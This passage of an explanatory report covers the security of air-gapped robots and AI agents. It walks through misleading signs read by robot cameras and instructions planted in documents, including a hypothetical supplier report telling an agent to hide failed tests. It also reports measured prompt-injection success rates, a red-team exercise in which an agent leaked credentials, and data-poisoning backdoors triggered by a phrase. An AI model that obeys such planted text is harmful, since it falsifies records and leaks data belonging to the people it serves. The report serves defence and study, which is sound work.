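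Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured this tradeoff with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Six existing defences made the models ignore many helpful signs along with the misleading ones. The researchers' own defence separates reading the scene from deciding what to do and judges whether each sign is reliable. It preserved more than 95% of helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Those rates measure whether a plan moved closer to the sign's instruction, and not every such shift would cause harm.

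Burbano and colleagues argue that authenticating instructions works only where the operator knows in advance who may give them, which is realistic on a fenced site such as a refinery but impossible on a public street. The operator could store on the robot a list of the site's real signs and their positions, and have the robot stop and wait when it finds an instruction that isn't on the list. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026), a test of how well robots follow visual cues, proposes a system of signs made specially for robots.

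### What disconnection changes

Disconnecting the refinery robot leaves this entry point open. A person doesn't need a network to put a sign or object in the camera's view, and a fence doesn't help if the camera can read a sign on the other side. Disconnection doesn't prevent preparation either, because an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the same model elsewhere. Burbano's team did this by sending images to the models and observing the answers, and found that access to InternVL's weights didn't really improve the attack.

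An attacker who relies on signs has trouble reaching many machines. One design may work on every robot with the same model, but someone has to bring a sign to each place and may get caught. This is also true when the robots are connected, but then the attacker could use a network instead, and disconnection removes that route.

The cost is the same as with false signals: nobody in the control room can spot a strange sign and stop the robot.

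All the success rates above come from researchers' own tests, and real interference can be much cruder. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. The cars stopped, although the cones didn't cause the software to misread anything. Even without an attacker, driverless cars have had trouble interpreting road workers' directions.

Known incidents are a poor measure of how often people mislead robots with signs, because a misled robot looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake, and the sign may be gone before anyone investigates. The planner's written reasoning could help investigators, since it mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks in the sorting tests. An operator who keeps that reasoning with the camera images would have a good chance of finding the cause, but on an offline robot it may go unread until a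 technician collects the logs.

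## Instructions hidden in documents an offline agent reads

Someone has to place a misleading sign where the refinery robot's camera will see it, but staff give documents to an agent on purpose. The robot's planner needs its work orders, and many office agents mainly read documents so they can summarise reports, sort invoices and draft replies. An air gap changes how those documents arrive but doesn't change their text.

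The words in a document matter because a language model handles them differently than an ordinary program does. If a supplier's letter contains the sentence "approve this invoice", an accounting program stores and prints it. The program takes its commands from its own code and the buttons a user presses, so an attacker usually needs a flaw in the program to turn stored text into a command. A language model doesn't separate commands from other text in this way. Software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the letter into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model works out what should come next. The software can label the part that came from the letter, but the labels are tokens too. Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions found there, but this only makes a model less likely to follow them.

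The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he writes that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. He also points out that models are useful because they follow written instructions. For example, a planner that ignored every instruction in a document could not carry out a work order.

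### An office agent behind an air gap

Suppose the refinery's purchasing department runs an agent on an air-gapped computer. The agent reads suppliers' reports, keeps the list of approved suppliers and drafts recommendations, which the purchasing manager signs. A valve maker sends in a test report with an instruction planted where a person skimming the report would miss it. It is an instruction for the agent to leave out the failed tests and mark the valves as approved.

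An inspection station would let the report through, since it contains no malicious software and the department asked for it.

If the agent follows the planted text, it can leave the failed tests out of its summary, change the supplier's entry on the approved list or any other file it has permission to change, and recommend an order that the manager then places. None of this requires a network, so this is a self-contained attack.

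The offline agent cannot send the department's contracts to the valve maker or fetch further instructions from outside. The valve maker can tell whether the hidden text worked only by whether an order arrives.

The damage an agent can do inside an air gap depends mostly on its permissions. An agent that can only read files and write a draft can do no worse than produce a false draft. One that can edit the supplier list can do harm that outlasts the report.

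The planted text can last too, if the agent copies it into notes that it reads at the start of each session. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of the company's security failures and fixes, says this problem is growing because agents now keep more information between sessions. It also warns that if one agent summarises a document for another, the second may trust the summary more than it would have trusted the document, because the summary came from another agent. Both problems can occur on an isolated network.

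### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three features that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The attacker puts instructions in the content, and the agent follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out. The theft fails if any one of the three features is missing.

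He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out. These fixes are good evidence that blocking that channel stops data theft, but they left the models as likely as before to follow instructions planted in text.

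Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Under the rule, developers should give an agent no more than two of three properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If the agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which makes a large difference for an offline agent.

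| Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | Behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs | Remains, since staff carry documents in |
| Private data | Can access sensitive systems or private data | Remains, and is often the reason for the gap |
| Outward communication | Can change state or communicate externally | Communication goes, but the agent can still change files and records |

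An air gap therefore removes one whole element of the trifecta but only half of Meta's third property. The purchasing agent is safe from remote theft by Willison's test, but it still has all three of Meta's properties because it reads suppliers' reports, sees confidential prices and edits the supplier list. Under Meta's test, somebody should therefore approve its changes. Meta's test is better for an operator who worries about sabotage or fraud as well as leaks.

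If the department takes away the agent's permission to edit anything, the agent satisfies the Rule of Two, but its summary can still be false. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, which the rule doesn't claim to prevent. That ranking makes sense for a question about holiday destinations but is harder to accept at a refinery, where people may use the summary to choose which valves will hold back the gas.

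The rule also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Disconnecting the agent mid-task protects the internal data from theft, but anything it read online is still in the text the model is processing and could still influence what it does next.

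### Products that cut the way out

Two large AI companies have built partial disconnection into their products. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the intended users as a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams. Lockdown Mode turns off several features, including agent mode, and restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network.

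Users can still upload files, so they are in much the same position as the purchasing manager. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting targets the last stage of a theft, when data leaves. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and produce a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that no data will escape. Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good to me", which fits his view that blocking the route out for data is the dependable fix.

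Lockdown Mode is software running on a connected service, so a programming error can make it fail. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around it. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. An attacker can't use such an error to reach the internet from a computer that has no internet connection.

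The setting has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works without network access by default and can normally change files only in the current project. In the cloud version, setup scripts first use the internet to install the software the task needs. Codex then removes any passwords and keys the user supplied for setup, and the agent starts work offline. This order is sensible because the secrets are gone before the agent reads anything. But downloaded packages often include documentation, and the agent may read text planted in it long after the connection has closed.

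OpenAI also treats stored web pages as a partial protection. They reduce an agent's exposure to newly planted text, but the company tells users to keep treating them as untrusted. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks of turning the connection on, including prompt injection, stolen code and malicious software, and advises reviewing the agent's output and log every time.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has similar defaults. Anthropic first wrote, in *Beyond permission prompts*, that such sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and connections, ensures that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In a more careful account from May 2026, it says that a compromised Claude in Cowork, its agent for office work, could still damage whatever is in the folder the user has shared. For the purchasing agent, that folder would contain the supplier list.

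The same account includes the clearest case for cutting the connection. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send out login credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as an attack, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. Without a network, Claude could not have completed any of the 24 thefts during the run.

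Filtering an agent's network traffic is less reliable than cutting it off. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could get Claude Cowork to send a user's documents out through an approved destination. The filter checked where the data was going and let it through because the destination was Anthropic's own service. Anthropic has fixed this and now treats approving a destination as granting every function the agent can reach there.

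Isolation also caused a problem that Anthropic hadn't planned for. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, so companies' security software couldn't monitor what happened there. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but that is slower than live monitoring. An air-gapped agent has the same problem if its logs stay on a drive until someone collects them.

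### How often planted instructions succeed

Companies now publish measured success rates for prompt injection attacks, and the rates depend as much on the test as on the model. The table gives results for models from 2026. The tests of planted text placed the instructions in material the agent was processing, such as a web page or a file.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
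| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, restricted setting, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's agent benchmark | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | 100, adapted to the model | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal tests of planted text | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
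| GPT-6 Astra | The same | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 15 | 8.5% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's February system card, the developer's published report on its abilities and risks. These figures show how much one model's results can vary between settings. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic's May account. The table includes two different benchmarks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, so comparing the Claude and GPT rows doesn't show which company's model is safer.

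OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement within two months. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks succeeded against Astra about an eighteenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Gray Swan attacks succeeded about a third as often. The internal gain is larger possibly because OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker used in those tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the internal percentages don't give the chance of a real break-in, which depends on who attacks and how often.

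Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for infected USB drives would give a 9.5% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.7 in 100 attempts, but Anthropic measured 5–6%. For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, the formula gives practically 100% after 200 attempts, compared with 78.6% in the test. The most likely reason for these gaps is that attacks almost never succeed on some tasks and succeed early on others.

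Disconnection makes repeated attacks harder, because the valve maker gets only one attempt with each report and learns little about the result. If it sent a report every month, the formula would give about a 37% chance of at least one success in a year at GPT-5.6 Sol's internal rate, and about 2.5% at Astra's. These figures are rough, since real attempts aren't independent and few suppliers could write attacks as good as OpenAI's. Still, the gap between them suggests that keeping an old model makes an offline agent much more vulnerable.

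Most air-gapped offices couldn't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models, because the companies don't release the weights. An office would have to test the model it actually uses. If that model's weights are public, an attacker can rehearse on a copy, as with misleading signs, and regain much of the feedback that the air gap removed.

In a test close to the offline case, OpenAI also gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board stored on the same machine. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. The test shows that a recent model acted on planted text while cut off from the internet, but OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke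 bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Many vendors sell filters that look for planted instructions before the model reads them. Willison distrusts these filters because he considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. In 2025, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adapted its attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

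A different approach is to accept that the model may follow planted text and limit what can happen when it does. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that sets out the steps, such as "find the test results in this report, then write a summary".
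2. The second model reads the documents and extracts what the program needs. It can't use any tools, so it can't change a file or send a message.
3. The ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before each action it checks the operator's rules, which might forbid sending one supplier's prices to another.

Planted text never reaches the model that chooses the steps, so it can't add a step. If the purchasing manager asked only for a summary, no wording in the valve maker's report could make the agent edit the supplier list. All three parts can run on an air-gapped computer.

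The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. It completed 77% of the tasks with provable security (an earlier version of the paper reported 67%), compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The proof covers the steps and the movement of data, provided the operator has written the right rules. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for such a guarantee, though the lost tasks may be ones an office needs, such as following legitimate instructions in a document.

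CaMeL doesn't guarantee a true summary. The second model still reads the planted text and may follow its instruction to leave out the failed tests. The researchers exclude attacks that change only the wording of an answer, not the steps or where the data goes. An air gap and CaMeL together would stop the agent from leaking the contracts and altering the supplier list, but a summary that omits the failed tests could still lead the manager to sign for faulty valves.

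Willison adds that designs like this help developers who are building an application but not people who connect ready-made tools to an agent themselves.

### People who carry out what the agent writes

An isolated agent is useful only if people read its output, so that output always leaves in some form. The purchasing department might ask the agent to draft a reply to the valve maker. If planted text has led the agent to include a competitor's price in the draft, the employee who copies the reply onto a drive and emails it completes the theft. The agent therefore still has Willison's third element, a way to send data out, but the data leaves only as fast as the office sends its correspondence.

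Asking a person to approve each reply helps less than it might seem. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones people would have caught. Still, a clerk who has approved 200 ordinary letters is unlikely to check the next one closely enough to notice a price that doesn't belong there.

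It is safer to keep the price out of the agent's reach. The department could start a fresh session for each supplier, with access to that supplier's documents only. The valve maker's text could then expose only what the valve maker already knew, no matter who carried the reply out. This is one of the arrangements Meta's rule permits, and it would add little work in an office that already deals with suppliers separately.

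People also carry out an agent's decisions, so an attack can have physical effects without any data leaving the system. The attack succeeds when the manager signs the order, and an air gap can't prevent that. A summary without the failed tests looks complete even to a careful reader, so the manager has to compare it with something the planted text can't influence. An ordinary program could count the failures in the report's table of results, because it wouldn't interpret the planted sentence as an instruction. That works only if the supplier sends its results in a fixed format and reports them honestly. For valves that hold back gas, the refinery could test a sample itself before installing the rest.

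## Updates carried in by hand

An update replaces the refinery robot's software, while an instruction planted in a document can only influence it. The technician who brings in the maker's monthly update carries code that will have full control of the robot, and sometimes a new language model for the planner. The operator can't just refuse updates, because they fix the flaws that other attacks exploit.

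### From the vendor to the robot

An update passes through seven steps, and the operator has to trust someone or something at each one.

| Step | Whom or what the operator trusts | What can go wrong even if the signature is valid |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor builds the update | The vendor's programmers and build computers | An intruder adds code before the vendor signs |
| The vendor signs it | Everyone who can use the signing key | An intruder signs with the real key |
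| Staff download it on a connected computer | The vendor's server and that computer | The server offers an old version |
| Staff check it for malicious software | The scanner | The scanner doesn't recognise new malicious code |
| A technician carries it across | The technician and the drive | The drive holds other files too |
| The robot verifies the signature | The key stored on the robot | The vendor has withdrawn that key |
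| The robot installs it | The robot's installer | The update is genuine but faulty |

To sign a file, the vendor computes its hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The robot stores the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to make them. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, but not who that was or whether the file was safe when it was signed.

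Attackers can steal a vendor's signing certificate or obtain one of their own, and as MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) points out, the resulting signature is valid. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026) describes how a group called BO Team came close to misusing a software developer's signature in 2025, after taking over its build system and signing server. The developer noticed suspicious connections and called in investigators, apparently before the group could attack the developer's customers.

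Signatures are especially useful for an offline robot because they stay with the file. Many update systems have relied instead on a secured connection to the vendor's server. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the common systems of the time and found that several, including Firefox's on Mac and Linux, had no other protection. A secured connection protects a file only until the download ends. If a technician then copies the file to a drive, anyone who can write to that drive can alter the update.

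The robot therefore has to check the signature itself so that it can detect any change made by the technician or an infected drive. If only the download computer checks the signature, the update can be changed on its way to the robot without being detected.

The scanner in the fourth step also needs updates, and those can be malicious too. In January 2026, attackers sent malware to users of the Indian antivirus program eScan through its own update server, according to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026). An inspection station running eScan could have been infected when it updated the scanner.

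### Malicious updates from the real vendor

In 2019, attackers got into the development process of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Early in 2020 they added a malicious file to Orion, which was then signed with the company's own certificate, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. About 18,000 customers installed the affected updates. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

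FireEye found that the malicious file did nothing for up to two weeks and then contacted a server the attackers controlled. The attackers pursued only a small fraction of the victims, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. On an isolated network, the file would have installed itself in the same way, but the attackers could not have sent it commands or received any data. CISA similarly advised that organisations could rebuild Orion and resume using it if the malicious file had made no outside contact, but had to assume a much wider compromise if there were signs of further activity.

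Isolation would also have blocked one of the remedies. Microsoft and other companies seized the attackers' internet domain in December 2020 and used it to send the malware a shutdown command, according to Unit 42. An isolated computer would not have received that command, so its owner would have had to remove the file by hand.

NotPetya, the most destructive attack of this kind, came through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used in 2017. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found a backdoor in three of that year's updates. According to CNCF's *NotPetya*, the attackers likely had access to M.E.Doc's signing keys as well as its update server. If so, stricter signature checks by customers would not have stopped the attack.

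The destructive program arrived separately from the updates. Every two minutes, the backdoor checked M.E.Doc's own update server for commands. On 27 June the attackers used an administrator's stolen login to make that server forward the requests to their own computer, which apparently sent back the destructive program. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* reports that the forwarding lasted about three hours and twenty minutes, and that Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. An air-gapped computer with the same update would have kept its data, because the backdoor could not have reached the server.

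NotPetya might have infected a computer on a private network, because it spread by itself between Windows computers. One machine that could reach the update server put its neighbours at risk even if they had no internet access.

A more recent case followed the same pattern. From 8 April 2026, the official website of DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images, offered installers that contained a backdoor and carried the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky (2026) saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries. On most machines, the attackers tried only to collect basic information, such as a list of installed software. They sent a second backdoor to about a dozen machines and misspelled some of the commands, which suggests a person was typing them. An isolated machine with the program installed would have run the first backdoor each time it started, but the attackers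 could not have sent it the second. The attack went unnoticed for about a month, which Kaspersky researcher Georgy Kucherin attributes to users' trust in signed software from an official site.

In all three cases an air gap would have prevented most or all of the harm. But these attackers were targeting connected computers, and using code that waited for orders let them choose their victims and stay hidden. A tampered update can do harm without waiting for orders. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a false update for cPGuard, a security program for web servers, ran on about 2,950 servers with full administrator rights. It needed a connection to steal passwords and keys, but with the same rights it could have erased the servers without one. Similarly, if a tampered update raised the refinery robot's speed limit, the robot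 could hit a pump without any orders from outside.

### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) assuming that an attacker will steal at least one of the vendor's keys. Older systems usually trusted a single key, so stealing it was enough to compromise them. In August 2008, an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat got malicious versions of a widely used program signed with the company's key, and there was no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting those versions.

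Under TUF, a machine accepts an update only if three conditions hold. Suppose that the update has valid signatures from $s$ different trusted keys, that its version number is $v$, and that its description expires on date $e$. The machine requires

$$s \ge t, \qquad v > v_{\text{installed}}, \qquad \text{today} < e$$

where $t$ is the number of signatures the vendor has decided on.

The first condition deals with stolen keys. If the vendor has three keys and requires two signatures, a thief needs two of them. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

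$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

compared with 5% for a single key. The improvement disappears if all three keys are on one server, because an intruder like BO Team would then get them together.

Checking the version number stops an attacker from sending a genuine old version with known flaws. The expiry date limits what Samuel and colleagues call a freeze attack, in which the attacker hides new updates by repeating an old answer from the server. Once that answer expires, the machine can detect that something is wrong.

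TUF also divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. One role lists the available updates, and another lists the current versions of the descriptions so that an attacker can't mix old and new. A third frequently signs a short-lived statement of what is newest. The root role says which keys the others may use, and can replace stolen ones. The third role's key may have to be on a public server, where it is more likely to be stolen, but a thief with only that key can delay updates, not forge them. *ASSURED* (2018) says vendors should keep the root keys physically disconnected from the internet. An air gap suits these keys because they are rarely needed and the machine holding them takes in almost no outside data.

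Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. One repository holds all the software, which people sign with keys they keep offline. A second, automated repository selects what each car should install. The car's more capable computers accept an update only if the two repositories agree, so an intruder who controls the automated one can't make them install new malicious code. The car also sends back a signed list of what each computer is running. The main computer passes updates on to the smaller ones, which check them again in case the main one has been taken over. The refinery robot's arm and lidar could check updates the same way, without a network.

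None of this would have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Samuel and colleagues assume that the vendor handles its code securely, but at SolarWinds the malicious file was in the product before anyone signed it. TUF is much better protection when attackers control only the server. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of the backup program AOMEI for five to ten minutes at a time, according to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026). Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram found in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (2026) that the program never checked whether those files were authentic. Checking them against signed descriptions would have exposed the change at once.

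### What an offline robot cannot know

The Update Framework (TUF) expects machines to check for updates regularly. An air-gapped robot can verify the signatures on updates a technician brings, but there are three things it can't determine.

A disconnected robot can't check whether a newer version exists. If it is running version 7 and the technician brings version 8, the robot will accept it, even if the maker released version 9 last week to fix a flaw in version 8. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) addresses how to guarantee that a vehicle can never install obsolete software. Any method needs a way to tell the vehicle which version is current.

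The robot also keeps accepting a stolen key after the maker withdraws it, until somebody brings a new list from the root role. Connected robots might get that list within hours, while an offline one with monthly deliveries could accept a thief's signature for weeks. The thief would still have to get a file onto the technician's drive.

Without a reliable clock, the machine can't tell whether an update has expired. Uptane's *Best practices* describes how a clock that is too far ahead makes the machine refuse current updates as expired, while one that is too far behind lets an attacker pass off old information as current. Checking expiry dates requires a clock accurate only to about a day, far less precise than Galileo's signatures require, so ordinary drift does little harm. But a flat battery that resets the clock by ten years is a serious problem. Taking the time from the satellite receiver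 creates another, because a false signal can carry a false time.

The robot can limit the damage by storing the date on the last update it accepted and rejecting any earlier clock time. This guards against a large step backwards, but doesn't help if the clock has stopped.

Expiry dates also have to suit the delivery schedule. A statement that expires after one day is useless if it takes a week to reach the robot, so the maker would have to issue one that lasts longer for offline customers. With a 45-day limit, an attacker who controls the download computer could hide a new version for up to 45 days before the robot detected the problem.

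Most of these gaps close if the download computer gets the latest version and the current list of keys from the maker just before each delivery, and a technician checks the robot's clock against a watch. An intruder on that computer could still withhold an update but couldn't forge one, because the robot doesn't rely on the computer to verify the software.

### How long a fix waits

Suppose the technician makes a delivery every 30 days and the maker publishes a fix at a random moment in between. If the fix appears $t$ days after the last delivery, it waits $30 - t$ days for the next one, and the average wait is

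$$\frac{1}{30}\int_0^{30}(30-t)\,dt = 15 \text{ days}$$

Testing starts only after the update is delivered. If deliveries are monthly and testing takes 10 days, the robot gets a fix 25 days after its release on average and 40 at worst, whereas a connected robot with the same testing would get it after 10. If the maker publishes on a fixed day each month, the operator can schedule the delivery for the next day and avoid most of the wait, except for urgent fixes.

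Attackers often move faster than this. CISA told Orion's users to install later updates within 48 hours of release. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that attackers began using the flaws exploited in 2023 about five days after the fix on average. The figure is probably lower now that AI models can work out from a fix what it repaired. An attacker could therefore have a working method against the robot for most of the 25 days, but far fewer attackers can reach a robot that is offline.

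Owners of industrial devices are often slow to patch them even when the devices are connected to a network. A 2017 study of more than 100,000 industrial devices on the internet found that fewer than 30% had moved to a corrected version within 60 days after a flaw was announced. The figure is old and doesn't cover isolated devices, which the researchers couldn't scan. Many owners wait for a planned shutdown, because stopping a plant to install software is expensive. The security rules for North America's main power grid allow 35 days to assess a patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing without it. Disconnection may add little delay at a plant that works to such a timetable.

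Weekly deliveries would cut the average wait to three and a half days but increase crossings from 12 a year to 52. If each delivery used a different drive, and drives were infected as often as those in the Mie offices, the yearly chance of bringing in at least one infected drive would rise from about 4% to about 18%. Monthly deliveries with extra trips for urgent fixes are probably better.

Late updates matter more for an AI agent than for a pump controller, because newer models have been much better at resisting planted instructions. A new model also takes longer to test than an update to a conventional program, for which a programmer can list the lines that changed. Nobody can predict a model's behavior by reading its weights, so the operator has to try it on many work orders and images.

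### Monitoring, recall and shutdown

A network link also lets a maker discover faults and correct them across a whole fleet. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled about 3,000 cars because their software could drive past a school bus that had stopped for children. It had already installed corrected software on all of them in November. Updating the cars by hand, at half an hour each, would have taken technicians 1,500 hours. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after the correction, so Waymo also needed to find out quickly how the new software was performing.

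Updating one offline refinery robot takes only one visit, and its operator can still receive the maker's warning by telephone. It is harder to discover a fault that the maker doesn't know about. Makers find many rare faults by comparing reports from hundreds of machines, and they have no reports from an offline robot until somebody sends its logs. A data diode that lets data out but not in would restore most of the monitoring.

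Carrying updates in by hand would not give anyone a way to stop the robot. A stop button on its body works if a person can reach it safely. The operator could also fit a simple radio receiver that only cuts power to the motors. This would add an entry point, but an attacker could use it only to stop the robot. That trade-off is reasonable for an inspection robot, but not for a machine that becomes dangerous when it stops, such as a drone in flight.

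Expiry dates are another way to withdraw a faulty model. The robot could require a new signed permit each week and stop safely when its permit ran out. If the operator decided at a random moment to withdraw the model and couldn't reach the robot, the robot would stop after three and a half days on average and seven at most. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, but it limits how long a forgotten or unreachable robot keeps running. The robot would also stop whenever the technician was late with a new permit.

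### When slow updating helps

Networks that deliver updates quickly can also spread faulty ones quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly. They could not receive a fix over the network, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

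A machine updated once a month would almost certainly have missed the bad release. If a bad release is available for a time $w$ and the operator downloads the newest version once every 30 days, the chance of downloading it is $w$ divided by 30 days.

| Bad release | Time before withdrawal or a clean version | Chance that a monthly download picks it up |
|---|---|---|
| AOMEI, one period of tampering | 5–10 minutes | 0.01–0.02% |
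| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 0.2% |
| M.E.Doc, May 2017 | 2 days | 7% |
| M.E.Doc, April 2017 | 10 days | 33% |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | About 4 weeks | About 90% |

Slow updating therefore protects well against a bad release that somebody notices quickly, but hardly at all against one that stays hidden for a month. The table also leaves out that an offline machine that picks up a bad release keeps it until the next delivery. With the May version of M.E.Doc, a connected computer would have run the backdoor for two days, while an offline one would have had a 7% chance of running it for 30 days, which also averages two days.

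An offline machine is much better off when a faulty update does its damage at once, as CrowdStrike's did, because it is less likely to install that update. But slow updating by itself doesn't help on average against a backdoor that waits for an opportunity. ESET suggests that fast updating may even have protected M.E.Doc's customers in May 2017. The attackers sent out ransomware on the 18th, but most customers had installed a clean version the day before and no longer had the backdoor.

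An operator can get some of the benefit deliberately by downloading each update and holding it for two weeks before installing it. That would have been long enough to hear about CrowdStrike's fault, the eScan malware and the false cPGuard update. eScan contained the malware within a day, and OPSSHIELD detected the false update within 12 hours, according to its *cPGuard security advisory* (2026). Two weeks would not have been long enough for DAEMON Tools or SolarWinds. The method also depends on vendors telling their customers about bad updates. AOMEI's maker received a warning in June 2026 but had not identified or notified the affected customers by 20 October, according to Martin and Greig's *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (2026).

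Holding an urgent security fix for two weeks would leave a known flaw unpatched, so the operator should install such fixes as soon as it has tried them on a spare robot. That trial would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes, because the update crashed computers. The DAEMON Tools backdoor would probably have passed, since the program kept working normally.

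## Tampering before delivery: data, model weights, software and hardware

An operator can hold back a monthly update, but the refinery robot arrives with its software, language model and circuit boards already installed. If someone tampered with any of them before delivery, an air gap will not remove the tampering. What the tampering can still do depends largely on whether it needs a live connection.

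The planner alone may have passed through several organisations. One company trained the model on text from the web, another adapted it for robots, and a public site hosted the files. The robot's maker then combined them with hundreds of third-party software packages.

### Poisoned training data

Developers collect most of a language model's training text from the web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in that text to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount for a large model.

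A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Of these, 36 were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and the other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, on half or double that ratio. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text, and trained three models for each combination of size, ratio and number of poisoned documents.

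The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without any further training. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so with 250 of them and the standard ratio, the poisoned share of the text for a model with $N$ parameters was

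$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N}$$

or 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 such documents.

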